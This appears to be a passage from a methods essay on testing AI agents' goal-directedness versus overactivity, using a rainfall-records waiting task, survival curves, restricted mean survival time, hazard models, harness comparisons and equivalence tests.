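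### Ability first, then progress

The tester should first check what each agent can do. In separate short runs, the agent completes a list of 20 checks, waits for 19 turns, says which tools can supply past rainfall, and says whether the user still wants a job after canceling it. If the agent fails one of these tests, the tester should not use the related condition to judge its goal pursuit.

Smaller differences in ability can also change the expected stopping point, as in the method of Everitt and colleagues. Suppose an agent gets nine out of ten checks right and has to repeat the others. Its ninth record takes 18 / 0.9 = 20 turns on average, and its tenth takes 22.2. It should therefore stop after nine records even if it is fully directed toward filling in the table.

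The exact stopping point deserves little weight, because a perfectly accurate agent in the high-value version would lose at most 4 entries by stopping anywhere from 8 to 11 records. The shift from about 5 records at low value to about 10 at high value is better evidence.

The next measure is progress per action. Bailey and colleagues calculated the share of a mouse's presses that earned a reward, counting only up to the last reward to exclude the unfinished final attempt. The equivalent in the waiting condition is the share of turns that contributed to a delivered record. The goal-directed agent's share is 110 out of 110. The overactive agent's four records required 20 turns but took about 81, so its share is about a quarter. In the checking condition, both agents score 100%.

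The tester should record badly formatted actions separately. Manakina and colleagues accepted only two exact sentences as actions and marked anything else as an error. In the rainfall test, a misspelled "wait" shouldn't count as a restless call.

### When agents stop

A survival curve shows the share of runs in which the agent is still using the service at each turn. The tester can estimate it with the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for runs cut off by the limit. In the checking condition, the goal-directed agent's curve should fall near turn 30 when the value is low and near turn 110 when it is high. The overactive agent's curve should stay flat until turn 150 at both values.

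Averages can hide the shape of these curves. In the experiment by Manakina and colleagues, 24.1% of agents took the marshmallow, but more than half of those did so at their first decision. Most of the agents that took it therefore did not give up gradually after trying to wait.

If most runs reach the limit, the median stopping point is unknown. The tester can still report the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time an agent keeps going before the limit. Both marshmallow studies included this measure:

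RMST(τ) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1)

Here S(m) is the estimated share of agents still going after m steps, and τ is the limit. The measure was 16.47 out of 20 steps for Bogdanov and colleagues' agents. In the rainfall test, making the records more valuable would raise the measure from about 30 turns to about 110 for the goal-directed agent but leave it at 150 for the overactive one.

A related model can estimate how value and the push affect the chance of interrupting a wait. If h is the chance that an agent interrupts on turn t of a wait, given that it has not done so yet, then

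ln[h / (1 − h)] = αₜ + β₁ × value + β₂ × push + β₃ × value × push

The term αₜ allows the chance of interrupting to change as the wait goes on. The variables for value and push are 1 when they are high or present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the push raises the chance of interrupting from 2% to 10% in the low-value version. The odds rise from 0.020 to 0.111, a factor of about 5.4, so β₂ is the natural logarithm of 5.4, or about 1.7. The last term shows whether the push has a different effect when the records are more valuable.

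The test needs separate models for interrupting a wait and for giving up on the service. An agent that often interrupts its wait but always returns to it is restless. If an agent switches to the archive after few interruptions, it may have decided that the record isn't worth the time.

### Comparing models and showing that nothing changed

The tester should report results for each combination of model and harness, rather than a single score for each model, because the harness can change how well a model waits. In SentinelBench, changing the waiting tool raised GPT-5.4's overall success from 68% to 75%, but made almost no difference to the small model Qwen 3.5 9B. On a version with tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 tasks with the watching tool and 56 with the pausing tool. Most failures with the pausing tool happened because the agent gave up too early.

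Findings from one model also may not apply to others. Manakina and colleagues found that agents were less likely to take the marshmallow when they couldn't see what other agents did. When Bogdanov and colleagues tested eight models, including the model from the first study, visibility had almost no effect on how often agents took it.

To generalize beyond rainfall, the tester needs many jobs of the same form, for example with laboratory samples or shipping records. Forty jobs would require 640 runs for each combination of model and harness. The tester should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole jobs rather than individual runs.

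The double dissociation also requires evidence that some effects are absent or very small, and a nonsignificant result can't provide this. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest using an equivalence test instead. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction.

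Suppose the tester decides that a difference of two forecast calls would matter. On average, agents make 0.4 more calls when the records are more valuable, and the differences between matched runs have a standard deviation of 5. An ordinary test finds no significant difference with either 13 or 40 jobs, but the equivalence test gives different answers:

| Number of jobs | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
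|---|---|---|
| 13 | −2.1 to 2.9 calls | Unclear |
| 40 | −0.9 to 1.7 calls | Any difference is smaller than two calls |

With 40 jobs, the whole interval lies within two calls of zero, so the tester can conclude that value has no meaningful effect on useless calls. The tester only needs to rule out that the push meaningfully increases waiting, since a decrease would fit the prediction.

### Results that would defeat the test

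The test would fail if its measures didn't agree across jobs. If an agent waited well for rainfall records but badly for laboratory results, its waiting score would describe those jobs rather than a general property of the agent. If an agent's forecast calls while idle didn't predict its calls after a cancellation, researchers would have little reason to treat both as signs of one activity level. Everitt and colleagues suggest that researchers would ideally measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

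The two changes might also fail to do what the tester intended. If telling an agent to be proactive brought more records from waiting, the agent may have read the instruction as a request to try harder at the job. If more valuable records brought as many extra forecast calls as that instruction did, value would be raising activity in general. If value changed nothing, the agent might not be pursuing the goal, or it might never have noticed how many addresses a record covered. Asking the agent about the addresses in a separate run would help distinguish these two explanations.

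Some agents might do too well for the test to tell them apart. When Manakina and colleagues removed the instructions that gave agents an age and a craving for sweets, nearly all the agents waited until the end. Longer waits could reveal differences, but if capable agents never interrupted a wait even under the push, the waiting condition couldn't measure how active they were.

The hardest case is an agent that can't wait even when waiting is its only task. Because it fails the ability test, its poor score in the waiting condition can't be used to measure its motivation to get the records. The ability test also can't show whether the agent lacks a skill or is too overactive to keep still, a problem that also arose with the methamphetamine mice.

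A tool that covers the whole wait in one call would help a little. If the agent then got many more records when they were more valuable, it would clearly be responding to the goal. But the tool removes the need for restraint, so the tester still wouldn't know why the agent couldn't wait without it.
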